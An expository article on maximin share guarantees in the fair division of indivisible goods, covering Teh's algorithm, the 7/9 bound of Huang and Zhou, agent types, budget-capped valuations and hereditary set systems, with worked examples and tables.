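Teh's algorithm removes one bundle at a time from an ordered instance. With k agents left, it finds the smallest q for which the remaining goods ranked 1, k + 1, 2k + 1, ..., (q − 1)k + 1 give some agent her full share. It then considers bundles of q goods in which the j-th best good ranks no higher than (j − 1)k + 1. Among those that satisfy at least one agent, it chooses the bundle whose best good is furthest down the ranking, breaking ties by the second-best good, and so on. If the ranking runs from best on the left to worst on the right, this is the rightmost acceptable bundle.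 Any agent satisfied by the bundle may receive it.

Teh illustrates the rule with two agents who both value nine goods at 13, 13, 13, 13, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The goods total 64, and each agent's share is 32 because the goods can be split equally into {13, 13, 3, 3} and {13, 13, 2, 2, 2}. The evenly spaced bundle of four goods is worth 13 + 13 + 3 + 2 = 31, which is less than 32, so q is 5. The table compares two acceptable bundles of that size.

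| Ranks removed | Values | Total | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 13, 13, 3, 2, 2 | 33 | 31 |
| 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 13, 13, 2, 2, 2 | 32 | 32 |

The evenly spaced bundle gives the first agent 1 more than she needs and leaves the second agent 1 short. Some earlier approximation algorithms move only the last good to the right, which is impossible here because it is already the last of the nine. Teh moves the first good as far as rank 3, since starting at rank 4 would leave only one good worth 13 in the bundle. The second good must then be at rank 4, and the other three can move to ranks 7, 8 and 9, which gives both agents exactly 32.

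Teh proves that this works in general by showing that after the rightmost bundle is removed, every other agent can still form k − 1 bundles, each worth her full share. The difficult case is when the removed bundle contains fewer goods from a high class than an equal division would give it, and more lower goods instead. If it falls short by e high goods, taking the extra lower goods may ruin up to e + 1 of the bundles that another agent planned to make from her lower goods. She had k of these and now needs only k − 1, so she has to replace at most e. She can use the e high goods that the removed bundle left behind, because each is worth at least as much as the lower goods in one of those bundles.

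This argument requires a limit on how much harm removing lower-ranked goods can do, which Teh proves separately for each of the three sets. The limit does not hold for all additive valuations. For example, an agent who values six goods at 5, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1 can make three bundles worth 6 each. If the limit held, she could still make at least one such bundle after losing the evenly spaced bundle {5, 3} and one more high-ranking good, the other 5, but the remaining goods are worth only 5 in total.

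The rule can also fail if a higher class falls only slightly short of the required value. Suppose two identical agents value one good at 100, two at 3 and 98 at 1. The lower goods total 104, so each agent's share is 102. The rule selects the goods worth 100 and 3, which leaves only 101 for the other agent. Identical agents always have an exact MMS allocation, so the algorithm fails here even though such an allocation exists.

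Ebadian and colleagues also asked about factored valuations with any number of different values. Teh notes that a 2025 theorem guarantees exact MMS allocations for all factored valuations of chores, but it does not apply to goods.

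## What fraction can be guaranteed for every additive valuation?

If agents can have any additive valuations, each can be guaranteed only part of her maximin share. Half is easy to guarantee, and the proof introduces the two tools used in every later improvement. Huang and Zhou (2025), in *An FPTAS for 7/9-Approximation to Maximin Share Allocations*, raised the best known fraction for any number of agents to 7/9.

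### A proof for one half

An agent whose maximin share is 0 can leave with nothing. We can scale every other agent's values so that her maximin share is 1. The goods together are then worth at least n to her, because she can divide them into n bundles worth at least 1 each.

The arbitrator finds a good that some agent values at 1/2 or more, gives it to her, and removes both from the problem. This is a valid reduction, so it doesn't lower any remaining agent's maximin share. The arbitrator repeats this step until no remaining agent values any remaining good at 1/2 or more. If k agents are left, each can still divide the remaining goods into k bundles worth at least 1 each to her, so those goods are worth at least k to her in total.

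The arbitrator now puts goods into a bag one at a time, in any order, until some agent values the bag at 1/2 or more. That agent takes the bag and leaves, and the arbitrator starts a new bag for the others. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*, compare this to the moving-knife method of cutting a cake, in which a knife slides across the cake until someone calls "stop".

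The goods cannot run out before every agent has a bag. An agent who is still waiting valued each bag that someone else took at less than 1/2 just before its last good went in, or she would have called out herself. That last good was also worth less than 1/2 to her, so the whole bag was worth less than 1. If j of the k agents have left with bags, the remaining goods are therefore worth at least k − j to her, which is at least 1 because she is still waiting. She would accept a bag containing everything that remains. Any goods left over at the end can go to anyone.

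The next table gives an example with three agents and nine goods.

| Agent | g₁ | g₂ | g₃ | g₄ | g₅ | g₆ | g₇ | g₈ | g₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Each line adds up to 36, and each agent can split the goods into three bundles worth 12 each. For A, the bundles are {g₁, g₂}, {g₃, g₄, g₇} and the other four goods. Each agent's maximin share is therefore 12, and the target is 6.

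Only g₁ is worth at least 6 by itself, and only to A, who takes it. B and C each value the other eight goods at 31. The arbitrator puts g₂ in the bag, making it worth 5 to B and 3 to C, and then adds g₃, making it worth 9 to B and 8 to C. Both agents call out at the same time, and the arbitrator gives the bag to B. C has lost goods worth 8 to her, which is less than her share of 12, and she values the remaining six goods at 23. The next bag holds g₄ and g₅, which are worth 7 to C, so she takes it, leaving four goods.

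### Which goods stand in the way of a better fraction

Suppose the target is a fraction α of each share. A bag that someone else takes is worth less than α to a waiting agent before the last good goes in. If that good is worth at most 1 − α to her, the full bag is worth less than 1 to her. Bag filling therefore works by itself when every good is worth at most 1 − α to everyone. Giving away single goods removes only those worth α or more. When α is 1/2, the two limits are equal, but for any higher target, goods worth between 1 − α and α remain a problem. At a target of 3/4, these are the goods worth between 1/4 and 3/4 of a share.

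Filling bags in an arbitrary order can fail when two agents both value four goods at 7, 7, 3 and 3. Each agent's maximin share is 10, so a target of 3/4 requires 7.5, and no single good is worth that much. If the arbitrator puts both goods worth 7 into the first bag, only 6 remains for the second agent. Putting one of the large goods in each bag avoids this.

Further valid reductions limit the number of large goods. They apply to ordered instances, which are again the only ones that need considering. With n agents left, the arbitrator offers the goods ranked n and n + 1 together. Any agent's MMS partition has only n bundles, so one of them must contain two of the best n + 1 goods. The agent can swap those two for the goods ranked n and n + 1, which are no better, so none of her other bundles loses value. If someone else then takes the two offered goods, she can move the rest of that bundle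 to her other n − 1 bundles, and her share does not fall.

The same argument works for offers of three goods from the best 2n + 1 and four goods from the best 3n + 1. If everyone refuses an offer, that limits how much each good further down the ranking can be worth. Huang and Zhou list these limits.

| Ranks offered together | Ranks that the refusal limits | Each is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
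| 1 | 1 and later | α |
| n, n + 1 | n + 1 and later | α/2 |
| 2n − 1, 2n, 2n + 1 | 2n + 1 and later | α/3 |
| 3n − 2, 3n − 1, 3n, 3n + 1 | 3n + 1 and later | α/4 |

For example, if the goods ranked n and n + 1 are together worth less than α, then the good ranked n + 1 and all goods ranked below it are each worth less than α/2.

The first two reductions are enough to prove a guarantee of 2/3. Suppose k agents remain and none of them accepts either offer at that target. Then the best k goods are each worth less than 2/3, and the others are each worth less than 1/3. The arbitrator starts each bag with one of the best k goods and fills it with the others. The last good added is worth less than 1/3, so each bag is again worth less than 1 to any agent still waiting.

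This time the proof must also show that enough small goods remain, because the large ones are reserved for later bags. If r agents are waiting, the remaining goods are worth at least r to each of them. The r − 1 large goods outside the current bag are worth less than 2/3 each. The bag's value can therefore reach at least r − 2(r − 1)/3 = (r + 2)/3, which is at least 1.

At a target of 3/4, the reduction with three goods makes every good after rank 2k worth less than 1/4. This bound again equals 1 − α, so each bag can start with two of the best 2k goods. The usual choice pairs the best with the worst of them, the second best with the second worst, and so on. But a starting pair can be worth more than 1 to some agent. Garg and Shahkar (2025), in *Improved MMS Approximations for Few Agent Types*, restate a lemma showing that, if each agent's MMS partition consists of bundles worth exactly 1,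 such a pair must consist of a good worth more than 2/3 and a good worth at most 1/3.

*Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* (2023) treats the agents who have such a pair separately. It adds a reduction that offers the best good together with the good ranked 2k + 1. If such an agent refuses this bundle at a target of 3/4, each good from rank 2k + 1 on is worth less than 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 to her. Her bags may start too large, but filling them with such small goods wastes very little value.

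When the target is above 3/4, even ordinary bags can use up too much value. If the target is 3/4 + δ, the last good added to a bag is worth less than 1/4 + δ/3. A bag that starts at 1 or less can then end at almost 1 + 4δ/3, so a proof has to offset the excess with bags worth less than 1.

### From 2/3 to 10/13

Kurokawa and colleagues were the first to prove a guarantee of 2/3, and others later found simpler and faster algorithms for it. Ghodsi and colleagues raised the fraction to 3/4 in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*. Garg and Taki then gave a fast algorithm for 3/4 and raised the guarantee to 3/4 + 1/(12n), where n is the number of agents. In 2024, Akrami and Garg proved a guarantee of 3/4 + 3/3836, about 0.7508, which was the first improvement on 3/4 that does not shrink as n grows.

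Heidari and colleagues proved a guarantee of 10/13, or about 0.769, of the maximin share. Earlier reductions offered bundles of goods at fixed ranks. Theirs choose the lowest-ranked last good that still makes the bundle acceptable to some agent. Removing such a bundle can lower another agent's maximin share, so the proof tracks how the values of her goods limit this loss and later recovers part of it. When several agents would accept a bundle, the algorithm assigns it provisionally to one of them and may pass it to another after the reductions end.

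### How the 7/9 algorithm works

Huang and Zhou also choose goods as far down the ranking as they can, but they mix reductions and bag filling in a single loop. One agent leaves in each round. Suppose k agents remain, and rank the remaining goods again from 1. An agent accepts a bundle if it is worth at least 7/9 of her threshold, which for now is her maximin share. The algorithm takes the first of these branches that applies:

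- **Pair.** Some agent accepts the goods ranked 1 and k + 1. The algorithm first tries the reductions with one, two and three goods. If they all fail, it keeps good 1 and gives it the lowest-ranked partner with which someone still accepts the pair.
- **Triple.** Some agent accepts the goods ranked 1, k + 1 and 2k + 1. The algorithm tries the reduction with three goods. If it fails, the bundle consists of good 1, a second good, and the good just after the second one, or good 2k + 1 if that comes later. The second good again ranks as low as possible.
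- **Bag filling.** Nobody accepts those three goods. The algorithm tries the reduction with four goods. If it fails, the bag starts with the goods ranked 1, k + 1 and 2k + 1 and takes in goods 3k + 1, 3k + 2 and so on until someone accepts.

Every bundle in the main branches contains the best remaining good, so large goods do not accumulate for the final rounds. The goods added to it are low-ranked, which keeps the bundle from being worth much more than anyone requires.

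These pairs and triples are not valid reductions, because the two goods in a pair may come from different bundles of another agent's MMS partition, and she may be unable to rebuild enough full bundles from what remains. In their proof, Huang and Zhou therefore track a separate witness allocation for each waiting agent. It divides the remaining goods into one bundle for each agent still waiting, and every bundle is valued using her valuation. The algorithm never computes these allocations.

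The witness starts as her MMS partition, with some values lowered so that each bundle is worth exactly 1. As the rounds pass, the proof may rearrange the witness items, lower their values further and divide small items between bundles. But for every j, the j-th best witness item must always be worth no more to her than the j-th best real good still available. Anything possible with the witness items is then possible with the real goods.

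When another agent leaves with a real bundle, the proof deletes one of the remaining agent's witness bundles. The deleted bundle must contain a different item for each good taken, ranked at least as high as that good. Suppose the other agent took goods 1 and ℓ, and the corresponding item 1 lies in witness bundle X and item ℓ in Y. The proof swaps item ℓ for everything in X except item 1, then deletes X, which now contains only items 1 and ℓ. Y now contains the rest of both bundles. If X and Y were each worth 1 to the remaining agent, Y is now worth 2 minus the value of the pair, which is less than 1 exactly when the pair is worth more than 1.

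Huang and Zhou illustrate this with three agents and seventeen goods. The next table follows the second agent, with all values in units of 1/54. Each agent's maximin share is 54, so the target is 42.

| Round | Real bundle | Taken by | Value to agent 2 | Her witness bundles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 54, 54, 54 |
| 1 (pair) | g₁, g₄ | Agent 1 | 55 | 54, 53 |
| 2 (bag filling) | g₂, g₅, g₇, g₉ | Agent 3 | 39 | 68 |
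| 3 (bag filling) | g₃, g₆, g₈, g₁₀, g₁₁ | Agent 2 | 44 | |

After the first round, the remaining goods are worth 107 to agent 2. She can no longer divide them into two bundles worth 54 each, so her maximin share has fallen. But the loss is only 1, and the second bag removes goods she values at less than a full share. She ends with goods worth 44 to her, and six small goods are left over.

The hard part of the proof is showing that such losses never add up to too much. The proof sorts the witness items by value. Those worth at least 2/9, which is 1 − 7/9, are "pebbles" and are never split. Those worth less than 4/27 are "water", which the proof can split between bundles as needed. Items in between are "ice", which the proof can treat as water when that helps.

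In most cases the aim is to make every witness bundle worth more than 7/9 + Δ, where Δ is the largest value of an item that is not a pebble. Each of the k bundles should also hold one of the best k items, one of the next k and one of the k after that. The argument for one half then works again. The witness items that match a bag are worth less than 7/9 to the waiting agent without the last one, which adds at most Δ. Her loss when an agent departs is therefore less than the value of one witness bundle.

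In one of the main cases, no ice remains, so Δ is below 4/27. Every bundle then stays at 25/27 or more, which is 7/9 + 4/27. In another case, there are enough pebbles and ice to form k groups, each with three pebbles and a fourth item worth at least 4/27. Each group is worth at least 22/27, which also exceeds 7/9.

### Finding the allocation without knowing the shares

Computing a maximin share exactly is NP-hard, so an algorithm that needs everyone's share as input is not fast in practice. Huang and Zhou avoid this by proving a stronger guarantee that holds for each agent separately. Their algorithm accepts any threshold tᵢ for each agent i. If an agent's threshold is no higher than her maximin share, she receives at least 7/9 of that threshold, even if the other thresholds are far too high. So if the algorithm fails to serve an agent, her threshold must be above her share.

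The search for suitable thresholds can therefore start high and move down. Each agent's threshold starts at her proportional share, which is at least her maximin share. If the algorithm fails, an unserved agent's threshold drops to 9/7 of her value for the best bundle she refused, so she would now just accept that bundle. The algorithm then runs again.

The new threshold can never fall below her maximin share. If it did, we could rerun the algorithm with her threshold set to her actual share. She would refuse the same bundles as before, because each is worth less than 7/9 of that share, and accept the same bundles as before, because her share is lower than her old threshold. The algorithm would therefore make the same choices and fail to serve her again, which contradicts the guarantee, since her threshold is now low enough for it to apply. Because no threshold falls below the corresponding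 share, a successful run gives everyone at least 7/9 of their maximin share.

Suppose two agents each value three goods at 10, 1 and 1. Their proportional shares are 6, so at first each requires about 4.67. The first agent takes the good worth 10, and the second refuses the other two because they are worth only 2. Her threshold drops to 18/7, and 7/9 of that is exactly 2. In the second run she accepts both goods, which are worth her full maximin share.

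The search needs at most on the order of n⁵m⁴ runs for n agents and m goods, and n⁷m⁵ steps in all. It is strongly polynomial, meaning the number of arithmetic steps depends only on n and m, not on the size of the numbers. The first version of the paper guaranteed only 7/9 − ε, in time that grew with 1/ε. Huang and Zhou credit the AI model GPT-6.1 Pro with proposing the construction that replaced it. They also used AI models to find errors in their original proof, which they corrected, and to develop a formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

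### Why this algorithm stops at 7/9

Huang and Zhou give an example with three identical agents that shows their analysis is tight. Two goods are worth 7/9 each, three are worth 1/3 each, and many tiny goods are worth 4/9 in total. Each agent's maximin share is 1, because she can add tiny goods worth 2/9 to each of the 7/9 goods and put the three 1/3 goods together.

At a target of 7/9, the first two agents each take a large good worth exactly 7/9, and the last agent takes the three medium goods. The algorithm may hand out the leftover dust in any way, so at least one of the first two agents may still end up with only 7/9.

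Raising the target slightly makes the algorithm fail. A large good is no longer enough, and if the dust is fine enough, adding one piece of it still falls short. The lowest-ranked good that makes up the difference is a medium one. The first two agents therefore each take a large and a medium good, together worth 10/9. The last agent is left with one medium good and the dust, worth 1/3 + 4/9 = 7/9, just below the new target.

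The difficulty comes from the algorithm's choice of a single partner, since several specks of dust would have completed either bundle using much less value. Identical agents can always receive their full shares, so the example does not rule out a better guarantee from a different algorithm. In late November 2026, papers by Lin and colleagues and by Feige and Grinberg still gave 7/9 as the best known fraction for every number of agents.

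### When agents do not report numbers

The algorithms for 7/9 and most other fractions use each agent's numerical value for each good. The guarantee is much weaker if the arbitrator knows only how each agent ranks the individual goods. Lin and colleagues report that the best possible fraction in that case is of order 1/log n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of agents n grows. Full shares are possible from rankings if the arbitrator scores each rank the same way for every agent, but those scores may bear little relation to the agents' actual gains.

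Agents can be guaranteed much more if they are asked which of two bundles they prefer. Earlier work showed that such comparisons are enough to guarantee each agent half of her maximin share, without asking for numerical values. Lin and colleagues show that, for any fixed ε and a large enough group of agents, comparisons are enough to guarantee 1 − ε of the maximin share. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of goods.

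### Few agents or few types of agent

Larger fractions can be guaranteed when there are only three or four agents. For three agents, researchers raised the guarantee from 3/4 to 7/8, then to 8/9, and Feige and Norkin reached 11/12 in 2022. For four agents, the best proven fraction is 4/5, from Ghodsi and colleagues, who also proved the general guarantee of 3/4.

A large group can also be easier to handle if its agents fall into a few types, with identical valuations within each type. Garg and Shahkar give the example of a shared office used by freelancers, start-ups and larger companies. With one type, every agent can receive a full maximin share. With two types, Garg and Shahkar guarantee each agent 4/5 of that agent's share, however many agents there are.

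Their algorithm first applies the reductions with one, two and three goods at a target of 4/5. Suppose s agents of the larger type and t of the smaller type remain, with all shares scaled to 1. The algorithm takes an MMS partition for the larger type and swaps goods until each bundle contains exactly one of the s + t best goods. The swaps can lower a bundle's value, but Garg and Shahkar show that it stays at 4/5 or more for the larger type. Agents of that type will therefore accept any bundle, so the smaller type can decide which ones they get.

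If agents of the smaller type accept at least t bundles, they take t of them and the larger type takes the rest. Otherwise, more than s bundles are worth less than 4/5 to the smaller type, and the larger type takes s of those. What remains is worth more than

s + t − 4s/5 = t + s/5 ≥ 6t/5

to each agent of the smaller type, because s is at least t. These t agents put the remaining goods back together and fill new bags, each starting with one of the t large goods that are left. Every other good is worth less than 2/5 to them, by the reduction with two goods. A bag thus costs a waiting agent less than 4/5 + 2/5 = 6/5, and there is enough for everyone.

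With three types, the two smaller ones may disagree about which bundles the largest type should take. Garg and Shahkar sort the bundles by which of the smaller types would accept them, then work through the cases to obtain 16/21, or about 0.762. That was the best fraction for three types when their paper appeared in March 2025, but the later general guarantees of 10/13 and 7/9 are higher. They did not extend the method further because the number of cases grows quickly with each added type.

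### The remaining gap

The next table compares the best guarantees with the best known upper limits, which come from counterexamples.

| Agents | Fraction always possible | No guarantee can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 11/12 (0.917) | 39/40 (0.975) |
| Four | 4/5 (0.800) | 20/21 (0.952) |
| Any number, two types | 4/5 (0.800) | 20/21 (0.952) |
| Any number | 7/9 (0.778) | 20/21 (0.952) |

The limit of 20/21 in the last three lines comes from the same instance of Ezra and Garbuz, which has four agents of two types. For an arbitrary group, the largest fraction that can be guaranteed lies between 7/9 and 20/21, a gap of 11/63, or about 17 percent of a maximin share. Since 2018, better algorithms have raised the guarantee from 3/4 to 7/9, less than 3 percentage points, while new counterexamples have lowered the upper limit from just under 1 to 20/21, almost 5 points.

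The fraction that can be guaranteed for every group depends on the group size with the lowest guarantee. That size must be finite, since the guarantee approaches the full share as n grows, but the known proofs give no useful bound on it. Feige and Grinberg's explicit estimate of how many agents their theorem needs starts above 2⁵⁶⁰⁰. For any real group of five or more agents with at least three different valuations, 7/9 is therefore still the best fraction an arbitrator can promise without looking at the values or the number of goods.

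## What happens when an additive valuation is capped by a budget?

An additive agent gains from every extra good she values, but many people reach a point where extra goods add no value. A bidder with 10 million to spend will pay at most 10 million for a set of paintings, even if her bids for the individual paintings would add up to more. A kitchen that serves 200 meals a day has no use for the ingredients for 300. Both have budget-additive valuations, with the bidder's money or the kitchen's capacity as the cap B.

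Additive valuations capped by a budget are submodular, and in some cases no allocation gives two submodular agents both more than 2/3 of their maximin shares. But budget-additive agents can be guaranteed the same fraction of their shares as additive agents, because the budget caps an agent's maximin share in the same way as it caps the value of a bundle.

### The capped share

Let a(S) be the uncapped, additive value of a bundle S, and let v(S) = min {a(S), B} be its capped value. Take any partition of the goods into bundles P₁, …, Pₙ. Capping every bundle and then finding the least valuable one gives the same number as finding the least valuable one and then capping it:

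min { v(P₁), …, v(Pₙ) } = min { B, a(P₁), …, a(Pₙ) }.

The right-hand side is as large as possible when the least uncapped value is as large as possible, so an MMS partition for a is also one for v, and

MMSₙ(v) = min { B, MMSₙ(a) }.

Now suppose an allocation gives the agent a bundle A worth at least a fraction α of her uncapped share, with α at most 1. Then

v(A) = min { a(A), B } ≥ min { α · MMSₙ(a), α · B } = α · MMSₙ(v).

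She therefore gets at least the same fraction of her capped share. The arbitrator can run any algorithm for additive agents on the uncapped values and keep the algorithm's guarantee. The caps may differ between agents, and some agents may have none.

The next table applies the formula to an agent who values six goods at 7, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 and shares them with two other agents.

| Cap | Value of all six goods | Proportional share | Values of {7, 2}, {5, 3}, {4, 3} | Maximin share |
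|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 10/3 | 9, 8, 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |

A cap of 10 leaves the maximin share at 7 but lowers the proportional share from 8 to 10/3. A cap of 6 is below 7, so it lowers the maximin share to 6. If the agent receives the goods worth 4 and 2, she gets 6/7 of her maximin share with no cap or a cap of 10, and all of it with a cap of 6.

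An agent with a cap of 6 might report that her best good is worth 6 instead of 7, since she can use no more than that. The arbitrator can accept this figure without harm, because any bundle containing the good is worth 6 to the agent either way. Both lists of values therefore describe the same capped valuation.

### What budget-additive agents inherit

Every positive result for additive agents now applies to budget-additive ones. They can always get 7/9 of their shares, or 11/12 if there are three of them. For every ε > 0, all the agents in a large enough group can get 1 − ε of their shares, by the theorem of Feige and Grinberg and Lin and colleagues. Agents can get their full shares if there are at most n + 5 goods, or if their uncapped values come from one of the classes with exact allocations, such as the class where each agent gives every good one of two values, which can differ between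 agents.

The impossibility results carry over too. An additive valuation is a budget-additive one whose cap never takes effect, so every counterexample for additive valuations is also a counterexample for budget-additive ones. For any number of agents, the largest fraction that can always be guaranteed is therefore the same for both classes.

A cap can also lower the value of some bundles and still leave an exact MMS allocation impossible. In Ezra and Garbuz's example with four agents and eleven goods, each agent's share is 21. If every agent has a cap of 21, the shares stay at 21 and no allocation gives everyone their share. If the caps are 20, the shares fall to 20, and some allocation gives every agent that much. If an agent's cap is at most 7/9 of her uncapped share, any allocation that meets the 7/9 guarantee for additive valuations gives her the full capped share.

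Cut-and-choose gives two budget-additive agents their maximin shares, though it can fail when the chooser's valuation is submodular. *Simultaneously Satisfying MXS and EFL* (2024) proves the property that makes it work. If the same goods are divided into k bundles in two ways, a budget-additive agent values the best bundle of either division at least as much as the worst bundle of the other. For additive valuations this follows by averaging, and capping every bundle's value at the budget cannot reverse the comparison. The better of the cutter's two bundles is therefore worth at least as much to the chooser as the worse bundle in her own MMS partition, which is her maximin share.

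### Other valuations and other curves

Neither proof relies on a being additive, so if agents in some class can always get a fraction α of their shares, they can still get it after each valuation is capped. This adds no new cases for submodular, XOS or subadditive valuations, because capping a valuation in one of these classes leaves it in the class, but it does for narrower classes, such as additive valuations with two values per agent.

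A cap is only one way for gains to diminish. Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*, consider valuations v(S) = φ(a(S)), where φ starts at 0, never decreases and is concave, meaning that its slope never rises. The square root is an example. The maximin share of v is φ applied to the additive share, for the same reason as with a cap. Concavity gives φ(αx) ≥ α · φ(x) for α between 0 and 1, so a bundle that provides at least a fraction α of the additive share also provides at least a fraction α of the share under v.

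An allocation that gives every agent her full maximin share under additive values still does so when an agent's value is a non-concave function of the sum, as long as a bundle with a larger sum is never worth less. A guarantee of only a fraction of the share may not carry over. If an agent's value is the square of the sum, 7/9 of her additive share gives her only 49/81, or about 60 percent, of her actual share. An agent who needs goods worth 7 to complete a project, and has no use for less, may get nothing from a bundle worth 6.

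A concave φ also preserves proportionality on average. Suppose a lottery over allocations gives an additive agent an expected value of at least 1/n of the whole. After applying φ, she still expects at least 1/n of the total value, because concavity gives a bundle with any fraction of the total sum at least that fraction of the total value.

### A budget for size instead of value

The word "budget" also describes a different restriction, in which each good has a size or price and the agent can use only goods whose total size or price is within her budget, like a traveller with a luggage limit. A bundle is then worth as much as its most valuable subset that fits within the budget.

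Suppose the sizes of the six goods equal their values and the budget is 6. The good worth 7 does not fit, so it is worthless to the agent, whereas under a value cap of 6 it would give her the maximum value of 6. Her maximin share is 5, from the bundles {5}, {4, 2} and {3, 3}. It cannot be 6, because three bundles worth 6 each would require usable goods worth 18, and the five that fit are worth 17. An algorithm that treats her valuation as additive might give her only the good worth 7, which meets her additive maximin share but has no value to her under the budget.

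An example with two agents and five goods shows that no algorithm can restore the additive guarantees. The first agent's size budget is 11 and the second's is 20.

| Good | Size | Value to the first agent | Value to the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| b | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| c | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| e | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The first agent can form {a, d} and {b, e}, each worth 12 to her, and the second can form {a, b} and {c, d, e}, each worth 12 to her. The goods are worth 24 in total to each agent, so both maximin shares are 12.

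The first agent gets more than 8 only if she has one of the goods a and b and one of the goods d and e. This leaves the second agent with one good of size 10, the good c and one small good. The good of size 10 and c have a total size of 21, which is over her budget, so she can get at most 6 + 3 = 9. No allocation therefore gives both agents more than 3/4 of their shares, although two agents with additive valuations can always both get their full shares.

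### Hereditary set systems

Li and Vetta (2018), in *The Fair Division of Hereditary Set Systems*, study a general model of goods that cannot all be used together. A hereditary set system is a list of usable bundles in which every subset of a usable bundle is also usable. All agents share the same list, but each has her own values for the goods. A usable bundle is worth the sum of its goods' values, and any other bundle is worth as much as its most valuable usable subset.

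These valuations are XOS, with one additive clause for each usable bundle. As Li and Vetta point out, they need not be submodular, because an extra good can make it worth switching to a different usable bundle.

Li and Vetta's algorithm gives out bundles with as few goods as possible. It first looks for a single good that gives some agent at least a fraction α of her share, then for a pair, then for a triple, and so on. When it finds such a bundle, that agent takes it and leaves. Giving away a single good is a valid reduction, as before, so we can assume that no remaining agent would accept a single good. We also assume that n agents remain and that all shares are 1.

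When α is 1/3, every agent gets a bundle. Suppose an agent is still waiting at the end, and consider a bundle of t goods that someone else took. If it were worth t/(t − 1) · α or more to the waiting agent, removing the good she values least would leave t − 1 goods worth at least α to her, and the algorithm would have found that smaller bundle earlier. Since t is at least 2, each bundle taken was therefore worth less than 2α, or 2/3, to her. Fewer than n bundles are gone, so more than n − 2n/3 = n/3 of value remains in the n usable bundles of her MMS partition. At least one of them still holds more than 1/3, and what is left of it is usable, so the algorithm would have offered it to her.

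This estimate overstates the loss, because a waiting agent can lose almost 2α only to a pair, and loses less than 3α/2 to a triple. It also counts harmless losses, since once part of a bundle is gone and less than α remains, she can lose the rest without being worse off. Li and Vetta raise the guarantee to 11/30, or about 0.367, by tracking which bundles of her MMS partition the pairs come from. They also give an instance in which the algorithm achieves at most 0.3738, so a much better fraction needs a different method.

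### One half by a lone divider

*Maximin Shares in Hereditary Set Systems* (Hummel, 2024) raises the guarantee to 1/2 with a procedure that extends cut-and-choose. One agent divides the remaining goods into as many usable bundles as there are agents left, each worth at least half her maximin share, and discards any goods that do not fit. The arbitrator then assigns some of the bundles to agents who accept them, making sure that no agent left without a bundle would have accepted any of those assigned. A result related to Hall's theorem guarantees that such an assignment exists and includes at least one agent. The agents who received bundles leave, and one of the others divides what remains.

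The procedure works if every later divider can still make enough bundles. Suppose a divider's MMS is scaled to 1 and k bundles have already been taken. She would have refused each of them, so each was worth less than 1/2 to her, and together they removed less than k/2. Bringing one bundle of her MMS partition below 1/2 requires removing more than 1/2 from it, so fewer than k of her n bundles can have fallen below 1/2. The rest are enough for the n − k remaining agents.

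This count holds only if the bundles are usable. If others could take goods that do not fit together, a bundle worth little to her might contain the best good from several bundles of her MMS partition, and one agent leaving with it could spoil all of them.

The argument also leaves some slack, because the divider can still reach her target after losing k bundles. If the target is a fraction α of her maximin share, this requires kα ≤ (k + 1)(1 − α), or α ≤ (k + 1)/(2k + 1). At most n − 1 agents leave before she divides, so everyone can get n/(2n − 1) of their share. That is 2/3 for two agents, 3/5 for three and 4/7 for four.

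For two agents, the best possible guarantee is 2/3 of the maximin share. In Hummel's example there are eight goods, and the usable bundles are {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6, 7}, {3, 4, 6}, {2, 7, 8} and all their subsets. The first agent values goods 4 and 8 at 0 and the rest at 1, while the second values goods 1 and 5 at 0 and the rest at 1. Both have a maximin share of 3, the first from {1, 2, 3} and {5, 6, 7}, the second from {3, 4, 6} and {2, 7, 8}. Each of the first agent's triples overlaps each of the second's, so one agent gets at most 2. The example extends to any number of agents, so the best guarantee for three or more lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

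### Do size budgets belong to this model?

The guarantees hold if all agents have the same size budget, because if a bundle fits, so does any part of it, and the same bundles fit everyone. With different budgets, whatever fits a small budget also fits a larger one. Hummel shows that the guarantees still hold if the remaining agent with the smallest budget always divides, since her bundles then fit everyone who is left. So agents with size budgets can always get at least half their maximin shares.

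The upper limit of 2/3 does not follow for size budgets, because no list of sizes produces exactly the four triples in Hummel's example. If {3, 4, 6} and {2, 7, 8} both fit a budget, the six goods have a total size of at most twice that budget. The same goods also form {3, 4, 8} and {2, 6, 7}, so at least one of these triples must fit too, but neither is among the four. Hummel cites an earlier upper limit of 3/4 for size budgets, and the example with five goods gives the same limit.

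The nesting disappears if the size of a good depends on who receives it, as when a task takes some employees longer than others. For this case, Sifat (2025), in *Algorithmic solutions for maximin share allocation under budget feasible constraints*, guarantees 2/3 for two agents and 4/15 for any number. Hummel proves that no guarantee can exceed 1/2 if the agents' lists of usable bundles are completely unrelated. The two-agent example is the XOS version of the square, where one agent can combine only goods in the same row and the other only goods in the same column. Agent-specific sizes cannot produce this example either, because if both rows fit within an agent's budget, at least one column does too.

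The two kinds of budget also differ in how hard the share is to compute. Under a value cap, the arbitrator can approximate the additive share as closely as she likes in polynomial time and then apply the cap. Under a size budget, an agent's maximin share is the highest value she can guarantee in the least valuable of n knapsacks of equal capacity. *Near-Tight Approximation Algorithms for Bottleneck Multiple Knapsack Problems* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves at least 2/3 − ε of that optimum for any fixed ε > 0. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 2/3 unless P = NP.

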